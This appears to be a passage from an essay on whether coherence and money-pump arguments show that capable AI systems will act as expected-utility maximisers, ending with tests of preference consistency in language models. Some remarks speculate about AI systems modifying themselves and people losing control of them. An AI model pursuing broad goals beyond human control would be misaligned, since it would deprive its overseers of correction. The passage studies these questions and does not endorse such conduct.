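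Another of Yudkowsky's examples does not need this assumption. A trader starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then gives one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. The trader finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than not trading for anyone who likes apples. An agent that chooses a whole policy has the same reason to avoid this as any other agent. But the example involves no risk, so it supports having consistent exchange rates between goods but does not support independence.

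Yudkowsky grants that his examples are not proofs and believes the real argument for expected utility is the complete class theorem. But that theorem does not rule out the $1M/$3M preferences, which need not lead to a dominated policy.

### Why capable systems might remain exploitable

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects both premises of the argument. He points out, against the first, that nobody has a money-pump argument for continuity. Suppose an AI system regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to remove any risk of this, however small. The system violates continuity but suffers no certain loss, since each penny reduces the risk. An adversary could not easily profit from it, because the system would consider whether the adversary was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

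Bales thinks the pumps for the other axioms plausibly apply to AI, and mentions Garrabrant's objection about independence only in a note. But that objection matters more than the one about continuity. Bales suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, but independence is the axiom that makes an agent weight utilities by their probabilities, so assuming it would mean assuming most of the conclusion.

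The case for the second premise is that developers and competition will make AI systems increasingly competent, and that exploitable systems are less competent. Bales replies that company boards also face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board of these three has the same kind of preferences as Mr. S. Presumably exploitation seldom threatens such boards, or voting has benefits that outweigh the danger.

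To pump a system, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the goods. Anyone that determined could instead lie to the system, threaten it or trade on better information, and the axioms protect against none of these. Satisfying the axioms also has costs:

- Developers could spend the same effort on other abilities, such as reasoning about financial markets.
- Exact expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable if the system describes the world in enough detail.
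- A system with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A may not want its successor to be transitive. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to replace C with A, which by the first system's preferences is paying to make things worse.

Bales concludes that concern about exploitation will probably push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers. The push should be greatest in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation, but the approximation need not be close. Even this conclusion may be too strong for independence, since a system that violates independence can still avoid exploitation by keeping to its plans.

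### Whether a theorem supports the argument

Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that writers on AI had long relied on theorems that do not exist. These theorems would show that any agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the results usually cited. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Leonard Savage's similar theorem do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch-book arguments restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses only by making further assumptions about how an agent chooses, so their conclusions are not theorems.

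Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, a rule much like his Caprice Rule. If the agent has foresight and its strict preferences are transitive, this rule never makes it act against a preference. To see why, suppose the agent has turned down A, the rule excludes X because X is worse than A, and the agent prefers X to the only other option, Y. Then Y is also worse than A by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

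Thornley concluded that without completeness, Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms probably fail as well. But the pumps against a strict cycle and against the $1M/$3M preferences do not depend on completeness, and Thornley's rule does not protect an agent from them.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, which is negative if it would demand payment, and that it never loses money overall on a series of switches that ends where it began. Then if it would pay to move from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, it must demand payment to move from w₃ to w₁, since otherwise the round trip would lose it money. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. By the end they agreed about the mathematics but not about how to describe it. Shah thought it unfair to call other writers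 mistaken because their plain-English summaries left out an assumption, though he had more sympathy for asking them to highlight completeness.

Another participant in these debates regards money pumps as engineering or survival arguments. On this view, they show which preferences can last in a hostile environment, not which are permissible. A sceptic replied that such an environment may have shaped human preferences, but that AI systems do not obviously face the same pressure. One could suppose that AI systems will modify themselves because they expect to face it, but this assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish.

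The first participant then suggested that cyclic preferences waste resources even without an exploiter. An agent that prefers being near bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots might walk between them forever. But it could also value the walking, and then nothing is wasted. And if a system is content to use up its time and energy like this, it competes less with people for resources, so there is less reason to worry about it. This is a more plausible account of what survives than the claim that all capable systems must satisfy the axioms. But on this account, an expected utility maximiser has no advantage over an agent that violates independence and reliably keeps to its plans.

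### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion might predict nothing. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah takes any policy at all and defines a utility function for it. If h is the history so far and a is an action, then

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 at each step where the agent follows the policy and less at any step where it doesn't. So a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit them.

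The same method works for an agent that is losing money. Bales describes one that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. If "a banana at time 1" and "a banana at time 2" are different outcomes, we can give each purchase enough utility to justify its price. We therefore learn nothing about what a system will do from the fact that it maximises some utility function over such outcomes.

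The prediction rules out some behaviour only if we restrict what counts as an outcome. Suppose utility may depend only on the fruit and money that the agent has at the end, and more money is better. Then no utility function fits the three trades, because the agent ends up with an apple when it could have had an apple and three more pennies. Herb's share purchases raised the same problem for transitivity. Gustafsson deals with it by asking which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about, but to predict a system's behaviour we need to know which differences the system actually cares about.

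Bales suggests looking for information about a system's goals in current training methods, or assuming that simple utility functions are more likely. A defender of Yudkowsky's essay argues that we expect advanced AI to be useful for certain tasks and to cope with many kinds of obstacle, which already narrows its possible goals. The defender concedes that applying a money pump to resolute or updateless agents would require extra assumptions about self-modification. If we know enough about a system's goals, the expected utility model may add little. Bales sees some truth in this, but recommends using the model alongside others, such as game theory.

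Shah also argues that a slightly wrong utility function need not be catastrophic. If a function of his kind wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the error does little harm. The fear of catastrophe makes sense for systems that pursue broad goals, but the axioms do not imply that a system has such goals.

### What a refusal reveals

If an AI system keeps its commitments, an observer may learn very little about its preferences from one choice. Suppose it reaches node 2 of the $1M/$3M tree and turns down a sure $1M for the coin toss. It could be any of several kinds of agent, and the table shows how each would choose there and in a case with no draw beforehand. In the table, the updateless agent's prior gave the offer only a small chance of arising.

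| Agent | After a successful draw | With no draw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with $3M worth 2.2 times $1M | toss | toss |
| $1M/$3M preferences, sophisticated | $1M | $1M |
| $1M/$3M preferences, resolute | toss | $1M |
| $1M/$3M preferences, updateless | toss | toss |

The refusal rules out only an unbound sophisticated agent. An observer who took it as proof that the system prefers the toss would be wrong if the system were a resolute agent. One who already knew that the system would take the $1M in a fresh choice might call the refusal inconsistent, although it is part of a consistent policy. Repeating the choice without a draw identifies the resolute agent, but distinguishing the updateless agent from the expected utility maximiser requires a case that the system had been almost certain it would face. A payment can also be misleading, because a system that pays $1,000 at node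 1 may be buying a commitment that it cannot get for less.

It is uncertain whether trained systems will behave like the updateless agent. Asked about machine-learning systems, Garrabrant said they probably would not be updateless by the time people lost control of them. He thinks that systems that understand how they work and can easily modify themselves might quickly become reflectively stable, and therefore updateless. He adds that the usual reasons to expect such systems to acquire a utility function are equally reasons to expect this. But as the Omega case showed, self-modification gives a system no reason to become updateless about what it already knows.

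### Measurements on language models

Researchers can test some of the axioms on language models. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of outcomes to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome in a pair.

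They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The model allows for some inconsistency in the answers, and a good fit means that a single ranking explains most of them.

- Transitivity: in random groups of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. Answers chosen by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.
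- Expected utility: the researchers compared the utility of a lottery, as inferred from a model's choices, with the average utility of its possible results. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, for instance when judging a party's election victory by its possible candidates.
- Choices in open-ended questions: the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

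The results are evidence against frequent cycles in the direct choices of large models from early 2025. They are weaker evidence about the other axioms. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot indicate that it is unable to compare the options. Detecting such a gap would require making one option slightly worse and checking whether the model then reliably chose the other. For independence, a small average error over many lotteries could hide larger errors in a few cases, such as choices between certainty and a slight risk, where the Allais preferences arise.

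None of these tests involves keeping to a plan, because each question stands alone, with no earlier decision, later offer or fee. A resolute agent and a sophisticated agent with the same preferences would give the same answers. To tell them apart, a researcher could describe a whole decision tree to a model, ask for its plan, carry out the draw and then offer the swap. The researcher could then compare the model's response with its answer to the same final choice in a new conversation, where it had made no plan.
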